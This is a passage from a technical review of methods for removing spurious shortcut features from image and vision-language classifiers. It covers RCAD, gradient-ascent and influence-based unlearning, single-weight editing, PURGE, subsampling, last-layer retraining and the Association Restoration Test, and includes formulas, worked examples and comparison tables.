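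For models that are linear in a fixed set of features and fit every training label, they derive a formula for this effect. Let $z$ be a training input with label $y$, let $z^s$ have the same noise but an unrelated picture, and let $f_{-}$ be the model trained without that example. Then, approximately,

$$f(z^s) = f_{-}(z^s) + \gamma\,\big[y - f_{-}(z)\big].$$

The first term cannot depend on the label, because the model has never trained on the example. The bracket is the error the model would have made on $z$ without training on it. $\gamma$ measures how similar $z$ and $z^s$ are in the model's features, after allowing for the other training examples. A model therefore memorises more noise when it generalises worse or when $\gamma$ is larger.

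The value of $\gamma$ depends on the network's activation function. If noise makes up half of the input, $\gamma$ in the linear approximation of a two-layer network is $0.5^2 = 0.25$ for one tested activation function and $0.5^8 \approx 0.004$ for another. In a related experiment on synthetic data, changing the activation function changed spurious accuracy but not test accuracy, so networks with the same test accuracy can rely on noise to different degrees.

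The formula also suggests that any method that improves test accuracy will tend to reduce spurious accuracy. So if RCAD had lower spurious accuracy than ERM, this alone would not show that it targets spurious features. To show that, RCAD would need to be compared with another method that has the same test accuracy.

### General regularisation as a rival explanation

RCAD may just be a good general regulariser that limits overfitting without targeting spurious features. It could do this by making the network less confident overall or by training it on strongly altered images.

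The strongest evidence for this explanation is a comparison in the RCAD paper itself, where label smoothing on distant adversarial images matched or beat RCAD on a few datasets. At a smoothing strength of 0.2, which worked best for ordinary label smoothing on most datasets, the target still gives the original label a probability of 0.8. If a target like this works as well as maximum entropy, the benefit may not come from making the network uncertain about an amplified feature.

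The adversarial direction also may not be mostly noise. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, found that image networks are most vulnerable to attack along the same directions they use to classify images. Reducing confidence along these directions would then affect useful features as well as spurious ones.

Some results count against the simplest version of this explanation, in which RCAD merely repeats the effect of label smoothing. Combining the two should then add little, but on the full CIFAR-100, adding RCAD to label smoothing raised accuracy from 77.4% to 79.1%, a larger gain than from adding RCAD to ERM. This may be because label smoothing keeps the network from becoming almost certain about its training images, so the input gradient stays larger and RCAD continues to move the images a useful distance.

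Step size also matters, but the evidence is not entirely clear. Setlur and colleagues found the threshold of about 0.5 on the 2,000-image dataset, where their main runs used a step size of 1.0. For most other datasets they used 0.5, about the same as the threshold. The unlearning argument requires RCAD's gains to come from images far from the originals, and it is not certain that they did on the larger datasets, though the threshold may well differ between datasets.

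An experiment with planted noise could separate the two explanations:

1. Add a random noise frame to each image in a small training set, as in the 2023 study.
2. Train networks with ERM, label smoothing, RCAD, and a version of RCAD that moves each image the same distance in a random direction.
3. Adjust the regularised methods until their test accuracies match.
4. Put each training frame around an unrelated test picture and count how often the network gives the label of the frame's original image.

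If RCAD makes networks follow the frames less often than the other methods at the same accuracy, it is removing noise features in particular. If the regularised methods give similar results, general regularisation is the simpler explanation. The random-direction version tests whether the adversarial direction matters. The last step should use an unrelated picture rather than a blank one, because RCAD trains networks to be uncertain about images that look unnatural.

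Each frame in this test appears on only one image, so the test measures memorisation. Randomly assigning a small set of reused frames could test chance correlations shared by several images, because some frames would appear more often with certain labels by chance.

*Boosting RL-Based Visual Reasoning with Selective Adversarial Entropy Intervention* (2025) has already used random noise as a control, in visual reasoning. Its method alters images adversarially to make a model's answers more varied while it learns to solve visual problems by trial and error. Random noise that was too weak hardly improved on the standard training method, because it had little effect on the entropy of the answers. The method aims to encourage exploration, so the result does not show whether a network has unlearned a feature.

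### Later tests and uses

No independent replication of RCAD's image results appears to have been published as of December 2026. The closest independent test, *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (late 2022), maximised entropy on heavily altered question-answering inputs. The models often remained overconfident on kinds of alteration that were absent from training. Training on several kinds reduced this problem but did not improve accuracy on data from other sources.

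The paper suggests that the altered inputs may have been too unnatural. This fits the concern that a network can learn to recognise altered inputs and lower its confidence only on those. The result is weak evidence against RCAD itself, because the alterations, unlike RCAD's, did not follow adversarial directions. The test also measured accuracy on new sources, while RCAD's main results are for images from the same source as the training data.

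Later papers have mostly cited RCAD or used related ideas for other purposes. Zhang and colleagues, for example, cite it in their work on robustness to attack. *AMUN* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2025) uses adversarial examples to unlearn data rather than to remove features.

Entropy maximisation is also used to make language models unlearn data. These models assign a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) raises the entropy only among the most likely tokens, because the rest contribute little to the output. RCAD instead spreads probability over every label. *ALTER* (2026) uses token entropy to guide unlearning and cites a related paper by the RCAD researchers. Both papers are evidence that the general idea is still in use, but neither tests whether RCAD removes spurious features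 from an image network.

Some later work on shortcuts generates altered images but gives them a definite label. Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, use an image generator to combine the part of an image that determines its label with elements from other classes. They then discard badly composed images, using the ERM network's predictions and the parts of the image behind them. The remaining images break the link between the shortcut and the label, so the network can learn the right answer from them instead of learning to be uncertain.

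## Unlearning a known shortcut

Someone who already knows that a network relies on the water behind the birds can target that feature directly, rather than moving images along the adversarial direction as RCAD does. Most methods for this adapt techniques from data unlearning. Depending on the method, the user must supply a list of the training examples that carry the shortcut, pairs of images that differ only in the shortcut, or examples of the shortcut on its own.

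### Gradient ascent on affected examples

Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. It starts from a trained network and splits the training data into a forget set $D_f$, whose examples carry the shortcut, and a retain set $D_r$ with the rest. Aylapuram, Elluru and Agarwal (2025), in *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning*, use the update

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta\big[L(D_f;\theta) - \alpha L(D_r;\theta)\big],$$

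with $\alpha = 1$. It raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set.

Raising the loss on an image penalises everything that helped the network classify it, so raising it on a waterbird on water may make the network unlearn the bird as well as the water. For example, a linear classifier with the logistic loss might have weights of 0.6 on the core feature (the bird) and 0.8 on the shortcut (the background). A waterbird on water has the value 1 for both features, so gradient ascent on this image changes the weights in the direction $(-0.20, -0.20)$, lowering both at the same rate. If the retain set includes a waterbird on land, which has the values 1 and $-1$, descent on that image contributes $(+0.55, -0.55)$. The total is $(+0.35, -0.75)$, which favours the core feature only because the retain set contains this counterexample to the shortcut.

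The result also depends on when we stop. If we follow these two gradients in very small steps, the weights eventually reach $(0.80, 0)$, the ideal result. After exactly twice that time they are $(0.6, -0.8)$, and the classifier relies on the shortcut as heavily as before, but with the opposite sign. The loss on the forget set has no upper limit, so nothing in the formula stops the process at the ideal weights.

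Aylapuram and colleagues also test two variants. One uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains a small correction $AB$, the product of two thin matrices. The other, SCRUB, trains the network to match a reference network's predictions on the retain set and to diverge from them on the forget set. For the reference, they use a network retrained without the forget set, which is the retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid.

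### Subtracting the influence of the shortcut

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning*, use pairs of examples instead of a forget set alone. Their method, Fast Model Debiasing (FMD), has three steps:

1. Collect pairs $c_i$ and $\bar c_i$ that have the same label but differ in the shortcut. The average difference between the network's predictions for the two, $B$, measures its reliance on the shortcut.
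2. Estimate how much each training example $z_k$ contributes to that reliance, using an influence function:

$$I(z_k) = -\nabla_\theta B^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_k).$$

3. Subtract the effect of the most harmful examples and add the effect of their counterparts $\bar z_k$:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \sum_k H^{-1}\big[\nabla_\theta L(z_k) - \nabla_\theta L(\bar z_k)\big].$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The product $H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z_k)$ estimates how the parameters would shift if example $z_k$ counted for slightly less in training, and $\nabla_\theta B$ converts that shift into a change in reliance.

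If the training set is no longer available, the pairs from step 1 can replace the training examples in step 3, and step 2 becomes unnecessary. In a test on coloured digits, this version took 0.06 seconds instead of 40 and reached 90.4% accuracy instead of 91.2%. The original classifier's accuracy was 65.2%.

The bracket in step 3 combines ascent on one image with descent on its counterpart, as in the linear example above. FMD takes a single step, but it can also overshoot. When the shortcut weight is already zero, the bracket still pushes it below zero. This happens because the update imitates replacing waterbirds on water with waterbirds on land, and replacing too many would create the opposite correlation.

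On CelebA's hair-colour task, Chen and colleagues used FMD to change only the last layer of a ResNet-18. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.4% to 87.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.9% to 93.4%. The update took 191 seconds, excluding the time to train the original network. Group DRO took 28,860 seconds and reached 84.4% in the worst group.

Real photographs rarely come in exact pairs. For CelebA, the researchers matched each image with one of a different person who had the same hair colour, the opposite gender and otherwise similar attributes. They drew these images from the test set, which probably gave FMD some information that the other methods lacked. FMD also needs labels for the shortcut, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation.

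Editing more layers did not always improve accuracy. On coloured digits where 99% of the training images had the matching colour, accuracy was 51.3% before the edit. It rose to 71.2% when FMD changed one layer, 74.2% with two and 61.5% with three. The influence estimate assumes a strictly convex loss, which is realistic for a regularised last layer but not for several layers together. This may explain the drop with three layers.

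FMD had mixed results on language models. On a test where a score of 50 means no preference for stereotypes, it improved BERT's gender score from 60.3 to 57.8 but worsened the race score of GPT-2, an early text generator, from 58.9 to 60.4.

### A comparison on three shortcuts

Aylapuram and colleagues applied these methods to three image tasks:

- identifying bird species in CUB-200, where some species appear mostly in distant shots
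- classifying CIFAR-10 images after adding a red patch to half of the training images of birds
- detecting smiles in CelebA, where far more of the smiling faces are women's

The forget set consisted of the distant shots in the first task and the birds with patches in the second. The "gap" columns show how much each method reduced the demographic parity gap, the difference between groups in how often the network gives a particular answer. A negative number means the gap grew.

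| Method | CUB-200 accuracy | CUB-200 gap | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 gap | CelebA accuracy | CelebA gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 78.7% | – | 85.5% | – | 94.2% | – |
| Retraining without the forget set | 63.0% | 95% | 75.7% | 83% | 92.3% | −30% |
| Gradient ascent | 64.4% | 94% | 78.3% | −9% | 50.9% | 97% |
| LoRA | 57.5% | 89% | 79.0% | 30% | 88.3% | −12% |
| SCRUB | 45.7% | 92% | 84.7% | 22% | 91.0% | 58% |
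| FMD | 65.1% | 95% | 80.4% | −35% | – | – |

Gradient ascent on CelebA gave the most impressive fairness result but also the least useful one. Its accuracy was 50.9% on a two-way task, which is about what guessing would give, and a classifier that guesses treats men and women alike. The researchers' combined score still ranks gradient ascent first on this dataset. In their abstract, they describe the accuracy loss across the study as minimal, but every method lost at least 13 points on CUB-200.

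Retraining on CelebA is perfect data unlearning, yet the gap between men and women grew by 30%. A better approximation to retraining would therefore not have solved the problem.

On CIFAR-10, FMD used pairs in which a mask hid the red patch, and the gap grew by 35%. Aylapuram and colleagues suggest that the patch's absence became a new shortcut. LoRA did better on this dataset, perhaps because the patch is a small, distinct cue that a small correction can suppress.

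Unlearning by gradient ascent was faster than retraining on CelebA, taking 80 seconds compared with 1,310. It was slower on the two smaller datasets, taking 299 seconds compared with 222 on one and 266 compared with 210 on the other.

### Training against a network that has learned the shortcut

Mitchell, Martínez del Rincón and McLaughlin (2024), in *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations*, train two networks side by side on the same batches. One, which they call the student, trains normally and is free to learn the shortcut. The other, the teacher, learns the same task with a penalty for responding to the input as the student does. Each batch involves these steps:

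1. Compute the student's saliency map $g_s$, the gradient of its output with respect to the input. Large entries mark the parts of the image that affect the output most.
2. Compute the same map $g_t$ for the teacher.
3. Scale both maps so that their largest entry has size 1. $\mathcal N$ stands for this scaling.
4. Train the teacher to classify correctly while making its map the opposite of the student's:

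$$\mathcal L_{\text{teacher}} = \lambda\,\ell(\hat y_t, y) + (1-\lambda)\,\big\|\mathcal N(-g_s) - \mathcal N(g_t)\big\|^2 .$$

UnLearning from Experience (ULE) depends on the student relying mainly on the shortcut. If a linear student has weights of 0.6 on the core feature and 0.8 on the shortcut, the target for the teacher's map is $(-0.75, -1)$. The penalty then works against the core feature almost as strongly as against the shortcut, and the classification loss has to offset that effect. Mitchell and colleagues explicitly assume that shortcuts are easier to learn than the real task. Where this assumption holds, ULE doesn't require anyone to specify the shortcut.

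The first test of ULE used handwritten digits. With a code for the label in the corner of every training image, ERM scored 85% on clean digits and ULE 95%. When each digit class had its own colour, ERM scored 21% on ordinary digits and ULE only 40%. The colour occupies the same pixels as the digit, so the two features are harder to separate. With no planted shortcut, ERM scored 99% and ULE 97%.

For photographs, Mitchell and colleagues usually train only the last layer of a pretrained network and compute the saliency maps from the activations that feed into it. With a ResNet-50, ULE reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.0% on Waterbirds and 85.3% on CelebA. On UrbanCars, which has two shortcuts, it reached 71.6%, compared with 28.4% for ERM. When the researchers trained the whole network from scratch on Waterbirds, ULE reached only 50.7% and ERM 23.5%, so much of the performance on photographs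 depends on the pretrained features.

The researchers chose ULE's $\lambda$, learning rate and strength of regularisation by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires group labels. They acknowledge this in the paper, but its result tables present ULE as free of group labels. The second network also adds computation, although that network can be small. A large vision transformer reached 91.7% on Waterbirds with a ResNet-18 as its student and 93.6% with a student of its own size.

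### Editing a single weight

Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, change just one weight per class in a finished network. They treat the shortcut as if it were a class of its own:

1. Copy the network, give the copy a new last layer that predicts the shortcut (water or land, for example), and train only that layer.
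2. Score every weight in the new layer by how strongly it contributes to recognising the shortcut and how specific it is to that task. The score combines the activations and gradients on each connection.
3. Find the corresponding weight $w_j$ in the original network's last layer and replace it with

$$w_j' = r\left(-\frac{\|w\|^2 - w_j^2 + 1}{w_j}\right) + (1-r)\,w_j ,$$

where $w$ contains all the weights for that class.

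4. Search for the value of $r$, between 0 and 1, that gives the best balance between worst-group and average accuracy.

At $r = 1$, the new decision boundary for the class is at right angles to the old one. This is different from ignoring the feature. For the weights $(0.6, 0.8)$, the formula changes the shortcut weight from 0.8 to $-1.7$. The weight is zero only when

$$r = \frac{w_j^2}{\|w\|^2 + 1},$$

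which is 0.32 in this example.

Hakemi and colleagues found that 13% worked best for Waterbirds and 65% for CelebA. The last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 weights for each class, so a single weight probably accounts for far less than 13% of the squared total. The edit therefore probably gives the weight a large value of the opposite sign, so that one neuron cancels the evidence about the background that many others pass to the output. This would explain how such a small edit can have such a large effect. It would also mean that the network still computes the shortcut and compensates for it, so later training might restore the network's reliance on it.

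Worst-group accuracy rose from 75.3% to 93.2% on Waterbirds and from 48.8% to 84.9% on CelebA. On MetaShift, a test with cats and dogs in different surroundings, it rose from 62.1% to 78.3%. The method does not need the original training data, but it does need examples that show or label the shortcut. For CelebA, Hakemi and colleagues used gender labels for all 202,599 images, including the validation and test images. The search for $r$ also relies on worst-group accuracy, although they list the method in their comparison as needing no group annotations.

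Changing one weight is not always enough. In a test on a network that sorts digits into even and odd, Hakemi and colleagues could remove most individual digits but not the 3. They suspect that the 3 shares too many of its features with other digits, such as the 8.

The weights may also help identify a shortcut that fine-tuning has introduced. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) subtracts the weights before fine-tuning from the weights afterwards and takes the top singular vectors of the difference, which are its main directions. Under certain assumptions, these recover the spurious factor without labels. The guarantee does not apply to natural correlations. In practice, someone has to inspect the directions and judge whether they represent a shortcut worth removing.

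### Vision-language models

Models that answer questions about images often report an object because its usual surroundings are present. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), from August, treats this as a problem of choosing the right retain and forget sets. Its framework, PURGE, builds them in three ways:

| Version | Retain set | Forget set |
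|---|---|---|
| PURGE-D | Images that show only the object | Images with the object masked out |
| PURGE-H | Questions that the model answers correctly | Questions that it gets wrong |
| PURGE-M | Images with the object but little of its usual context | Images with the usual context but no object |

An image that shows an object's typical background without the object is an amplified sample. RCAD would maximise the entropy of the model's prediction on such an image. PURGE instead trains the model to stop answering yes to a question like "Is there a boat in the image?", because the correct answer is definitely no.

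The most successful unlearning objective was negative preference optimisation (NPO). It adds this term to the ordinary loss on the retain set:

$$\frac{2\lambda}{\beta}\,\mathbb E_{D_f}\log\!\left[1 + \left(\frac{P_\theta(y_f\mid x)}{P_{\theta_0}(y_f\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right],$$

where $y_f$ is the unwanted answer, $\theta_0$ are the original parameters and $\beta$ sets how sharply the penalty responds to the ratio. Gradient ascent pushes the log-probability of the unwanted answer down with a constant force of $\lambda$, however low it already is. NPO starts with the same force, but with $\beta = 1$ the force has dropped to $0.18\lambda$ by the time the probability is a tenth of its original value. This makes the runaway behaviour of gradient ascent less likely.

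The table gives results for PURGE-M with NPO on a held-out part of the dataset built for the study.

| Model | Overall accuracy, before | Overall accuracy, after | Worst group, before | Worst group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 54.4% | 77.5% | 32.0% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.7% | 82.9% | 46.3% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.8% | 77.2% | 47.5% | 59.2% |

A further test used images that showed an object's usual context without the object. The original model reported the missing object in 56–65% of cases, and the PURGE models did so in 12–23%. The PURGE models had not simply learned to answer no, since LLaVA's recall (the share of objects present that it reports) rose from 54.5% to 96.2% on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell which objects are present. However, POPE asks the same kind of question as PURGE's training data, so practice with the format may have contributed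 to the rise.

PURGE introduced few new errors. On MM-SpuBench, a 2,400-question test of spurious correlations, it corrected 464 of LLaVA's wrong answers and made 18 correct ones wrong. These counts imply an accuracy of 78.3%, but the paper gives 71.9% elsewhere for what appears to be the same model, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

The experiment with CLIP, a model that matches images to text, helps separate the effect of unlearning from the effect of the data. On Waterbirds, the pretrained model had a worst-group accuracy of 44.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning on data derived from Waterbirds for the study raised this to 77.1%, and PURGE-M with NPO raised it to 79.6%. Unlearning therefore improved worst-group accuracy by only 2.5 points over fine-tuning, although average accuracy was much higher with PURGE-M (90.9%) than with fine-tuning (81.3%).

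Depending on the version, PURGE needs object masks, altered images or an object detector, and mistakes in any of these end up in the training sets. It is also less effective when the object and its background are hard to separate.

### When the network already fits all its data

Gradient ascent and similar methods depend on loss gradients, which vanish in a network that fits all its training data. Block and colleagues prove a theorem about this, but it requires an exact minimum of the loss. Networks trained with the usual logarithmic loss never quite reach one, so their gradients are small but not zero. Gradient ascent therefore starts very slowly on these networks and speeds up as the loss rises.

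Gradient ascent can do great damage once it starts to change a network. In one experiment, Block and colleagues trained a network on points from a sine curve mixed with false points, then tried to unlearn the false ones. After 100 passes through the data, gradient ascent produced a function that missed the curve by 27.7 at its worst point. After 1,000 passes it missed by 1,700, although the curve only ranges from $-1$ to 1.

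Their own method, MinNorm-OG, avoids loss gradients when it decides what to forget. It uses the gradients of the network's outputs, which do not vanish, to find a change $\Delta$ that makes the parameters smaller without disturbing the retained predictions:

$$\min_\Delta\ \|\theta+\Delta\|^2 + \lambda\|\Delta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla_\theta f(\theta, x_i)\cdot\Delta = 0 \ \text{ for retained } x_i .$$

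It alternates this step with ordinary training on the retain set. On the sine curve, its worst error after 100 passes was 1.07.

This solves data unlearning, but it can make a shortcut worse. Suppose a linear classifier must give a score of 1 to a waterbird on water, $(1, 1)$, and to a waterbird on land, $(1, -1)$. The smallest weights that fit both images are $(1, 0)$, which ignore the background. If the classifier perfectly unlearns the bird on land, the smallest weights that fit the remaining image are $(0.5, 0.5)$, which rely on the background as much as on the bird. If it unlearns the bird on water instead, the weights become $(0.5, -0.5)$, so a water background lowers the score.

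Block and colleagues trained a network on zeros and ones in two colours, then tested methods for making it forget every digit with the "wrong" colour. Colour perfectly predicts the label in the remaining data and is easier to learn than shape, so the correct unlearned model classifies by colour alone. MinNorm-OG reached this result in five passes using 1% of the retained data. NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent and descent, needed eight passes, and SCRUB needed ten. Both follow loss gradients, so vanishing gradients slowed them but did not stop them.

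The results in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (Alon and Dar, 2025) seem at first to contradict the theorem. Alon and Dar varied the width of several image networks, tuned each unlearning method separately for every width, and typically tried to make the networks forget 200 examples. Unlearning worked best on the overparameterised networks, including when the method followed loss gradients.

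Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of success. Block and colleagues want the particular model that training on the retain set would produce. For Alon and Dar, "bias removal" succeeds when the network gets the forgotten examples wrong and remains accurate on others. A wide network can do this by changing its predictions in small regions around those examples. Alon and Dar compared predictions before and after unlearning across 300 planes through the input space, and found that wide networks' predictions changed more near the forgotten examples and less elsewhere.

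Alon and Dar also tested a method that uses only the retain set and shrinks unneeded weights. It failed to remove bias from overparameterised networks. This result agrees with the other study and is what one would expect if the retained data contain no information about what to forget.

Unlearning a shortcut requires more than a local change. A network that has changed its answers on 200 photographs of waterbirds on water, and on similar images, may still use the water in every other photograph. The finding that wide networks unlearn well therefore does not apply to unlearning features.

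### Remedies that do not unlearn

In the linear example, keeping one image of each kind gave the ideal weights. This suggests that data unlearning should aim to forget only the surplus majority examples, so that the groups are equal in size. Perfect unlearning would then give the same network as training on the balanced subset from the start, which is known as subsampling.

Sagawa and colleagues tried subsampling in their 2020 study of model size. Cutting each of CelebA's four groups to the size of the smallest leaves 5,548 images, or 3.4% of the training data. Training on this subset gave a worst-group error of 15.1%, or 84.9% accuracy. This is level with the single-weight edit (see the next table), though the networks and tuning differed between studies.

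| Method | Worst-group accuracy, Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy, CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60.0–75.3% | 41.1–48.8% |
| Subsampling | – | 84.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| FMD | – | 87.2% |
| ULE, ResNet-50 | 89.0% | 85.3% |
| Single-weight edit | 93.2% | 84.9% |

Subsampling removes the shortcut but strengthens chance correlations, because it leaves fewer training images. Balancing the groups in Waterbirds would leave only 224 of its 4,795 images. By the earlier formulas, the strongest chance correlation between the labels and any of 3,072 independent noise features would then rise from about 0.06 to 0.27. This makes a network more likely to rely on noise features, particularly if it isn't pretrained. RCAD's gains over ERM were largest on small datasets, so combining it with subsampling might help, but this is untested.

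Last-layer retraining largely avoids that drawback. It keeps the features that ERM learned from the full dataset and fits a new last layer on a small set in which the shortcut does not predict the label. This can work because networks trained by ERM often also learn the core feature but give it too little weight. Hakemi and colleagues report the figures in the table for deep feature reweighting (DFR), the best-known version.

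FMD, the single-weight edit and most of the ULE experiments also change only the last layer, so last-layer retraining is the natural baseline for them. In the table, it is within a point of the best result on Waterbirds and has the highest figure on CelebA. All these methods depend on the features learned by the earlier layers. In Mitchell and colleagues' comparison of networks trained from scratch on Waterbirds, last-layer retraining reached 50.8% and ULE 50.7%.

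A more selective option is to prune only the examples that contain the shortcut and are hard to classify from the core feature. A photograph of a blurred waterbird on a clear lake strongly pushes a network to learn the lake, because the loss would stay high if it used only the bird. Removing such examples could weaken the shortcut and discard less data than balancing the groups would. But pruning by difficulty alone could backfire by removing examples worth keeping, such as clear photographs of waterbirds on land, which are also hard for a network that relies on the background.

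Memorisation scores could guide the selection when group labels are missing. Bayat and colleagues found that minority images in Waterbirds have higher scores under ERM, so dropping some of the low-scoring images would raise the minority's share. Mislabelled images also tend to have high scores, so someone should check the labels first.

The simplest change is to raise the learning rate. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* finds that training with large learning rates makes networks more robust to shortcuts. This requires no extra data or knowledge of the shortcut, but only someone who can still train the network can do it, and they can't choose which feature the network stops using.

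### Which method to use

All of these methods need some data in which the shortcut and the label disagree, if only to choose settings and check the result.

| Method | What it requires | When it is the better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, LoRA or SCRUB | A list of affected examples, a retain set with counterexamples, and a stopping rule | The shortcut is small and distinct, such as a patch, and retraining is too expensive |
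| FMD | Pairs that differ in the shortcut, and access to the parameters | Good pairs are easy to make and the training data are unavailable |
| ULE | A second network, and a shortcut that is easier to learn than the core feature | The shortcut is hard to label in the training set |
| Single-weight edit | Examples of the shortcut, and worst-group accuracy to set the strength | A finished network needs a quick correction of adjustable strength |
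| PURGE | Masks, altered images or an object detector, and fine-tuning | A vision-language model reports objects that are missing from the image |
| Subsampling | Group labels for the training set, and enough examples in the smallest group | The dataset is large and retraining is affordable |
| Last-layer retraining | A small set in which the shortcut does not predict the label | The network already represents the core feature well, as many pretrained networks do |
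| Pruning or memorisation-guided selection | Difficulty or memorisation scores, reliable labels, and retraining | Balancing the groups would discard too much data |
| Large learning rate | A new training run | Nobody has trained the final network yet, or as an addition to another method |

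## Checking whether the feature is gone or only suppressed

A network that classifies waterbirds on land correctly after one of these edits may have stopped using the background. Or it may still use the background, but too weakly to change many answers, or still encode it in earlier layers while the last layer ignores it. Worst-group accuracy can be the same in all three cases. The difference matters if someone trains the network further, or if the background is more prominent in deployment than in the test.

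### Errors, readability and use

Worst-group accuracy partly shows whether a network still makes the mistakes that the shortcut would predict. Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, add a second measure, the conflict shortcut rate. It uses only conflicting images, such as waterbirds on land, where the spurious attribute points to the wrong label. If $\pi(a)$ is the label that usually goes with attribute $a$, the rate is

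$$\text{CSR} = \Pr\big(\hat y = \pi(a)\ \big|\ y \ne \pi(a)\big).$$

With two labels, every mistake on a conflicting image matches the shortcut's label, so the rate is just the error rate on those images. With more labels, the rate separates shortcut errors from other errors. It pools the conflicting groups, so it can be low even when the network gets most of a small group wrong. On CelebA, Lu and Ji's ERM network had a rate of only 13.6% but a worst-group accuracy of 36.7%, because dark-haired women far outnumber blond men.

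A linear probe tests whether the attribute can still be read from the network's internal representation. Researchers freeze the network, collect its activations just before the last layer, and train a new linear classifier to predict the attribute from them. Lu and Ji do this separately within each class, so that the probe cannot use the type of bird to predict the background.

On Waterbirds, the probe identified the background with 85.0% accuracy in the ERM network, and with 84.6% accuracy on average after seven methods meant to reduce reliance on it. On CelebA the figures were 77.6% and 77.4%. Last-layer retraining could not have changed the probe's accuracy, because it leaves the earlier layers unchanged. But four of the methods were designed to make the attribute unpredictable from the activations the probe used, and the averages suggest that they largely failed.

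A probe can sometimes read an attribute from a network even when that attribute doesn't affect the network's predictions. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* found that probes did about as well on a network trained on balanced data as on networks trained on skewed data, although the network trained on balanced data had much higher worst-group accuracy.

To find out whether the original last layer still uses the attribute, we have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Suppose a network represents each photograph with two numbers, one for the bird and one for the background, and a waterbird on land is $(1, -1)$. A positive score from the last layer means "waterbird".

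| Last-layer weights | Score | Score with the background tripled |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.8) | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| (0.8, 0.4) | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

A probe could read the background perfectly in all three cases. The second and third networks both classify the bird correctly, but the second does so only while the background signal stays weak.

### The Association Restoration Test

Lu and Ji's Association Restoration Test (ART), from July 2026, does something similar in a real network. It needs images with labels for both the class and the spurious attribute, and works on the activations $h$ just before the last layer:

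1. **Find the direction.** Within each class $c$, subtract the class mean $\mu_c$ from the activations and remove half of whatever lies along the direction that separates the classes. The difference between the averages for the two attribute values, scaled to length 1, is the direction $u_c$.
2. **Gate it.** Skip the class if either attribute value has fewer than 20 images, or if the two groups' averages along $u_c$ are no more than half a standard deviation apart.
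3. **Amplify it.** For each test image, compute

$$h' = h + \beta\,u_c u_c^{T}(h - \mu_c), \qquad \beta = 2,$$

which triples the image's deviation from the class mean along $u_c$.

4. **Rerun the classifier.** Give $h'$ to the original last layer and measure the fall in worst-group accuracy and the rise in the conflict shortcut rate.

If $w$ is the difference between the last layer's weights for the two labels, the amplification changes the score by $\beta\,(w\cdot u_c)\,u_c^{T}(h-\mu_c)$. The change is zero when $w$ is perpendicular to $u_c$. In the two-number example, a network passes if its shortcut weight is less than a third of its core weight. A "restorable" shortcut is therefore one the last layer still uses, though perhaps too weakly to cause mistakes on ordinary images.

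Lu and Ji tested ResNet-50 networks on Waterbirds, about a tenth of CelebA, and SpuCoDogs. In SpuCoDogs, the task is to tell small dogs from big ones, and the shortcut is whether the setting is indoors or outdoors. The last four methods in the table are adapted from data unlearning methods. SalUn updates only the weights that most affect what the network should forget, and SSD shrinks such weights. All changes are in percentage points.

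| Method | Worst group before, Waterbirds | Fall, Waterbirds | Rise in CSR, Waterbirds | Fall, CelebA | Fall, SpuCoDogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 11.8% | 7.3 | 35.9 | 22.8 | 31.4 |
| Balanced retraining | 50.3% | 3.0 | −7.0 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Last-layer retraining | 81.3% | 9.2 | 38.2 | 24.5 | 11.4 |
| Group DRO | 64.0% | 8.7 | 17.6 | 23.7 | 10.8 |
| JTT | 30.3% | 7.1 | 18.0 | 26.8 | 11.4 |
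| NegGrad+, adapted | 38.9% | 28.2 | 37.0 | 35.7 | 36.2 |
| SCRUB, adapted | 28.3% | 19.9 | 38.4 | 32.8 | 45.8 |
| SalUn, adapted | 20.6% | 12.8 | 39.4 | 28.9 | 44.4 |
| SSD, adapted | 36.8% | 20.1 | 42.6 | 47.8 | 21.0 |

Balanced retraining, which restarts from the pretrained network and trains on group-balanced data, was the only method that did well on all three datasets. The adapted unlearning methods did badly on all of them. Last-layer retraining, group DRO and JTT were in between, and on CelebA they lost about as much as ERM.

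Lu and Ji describe last-layer retraining as closer to "functional decoupling", in which the attribute remains readable but the last layer no longer responds to it. But their Waterbirds figures for this method are inconsistent. After amplification, worst-group accuracy is $81.3 - 9.2 = 72.1\%$, while the conflict shortcut rate is $17.2 + 38.2 = 55.4\%$. At that shortcut rate, the network classifies only 44.6% of the conflicting images correctly, so accuracy on at least one of the two conflicting groups, and therefore worst-group accuracy, can be at most 44.6%. Unless the two measures come from different images, one of them is wrong. The worst-group accuracy suggests that the shortcut has little influence, whereas the shortcut rate suggests that it is easy to restore. The figures for JTT on SpuCoDogs are inconsistent in the same way even before amplification.

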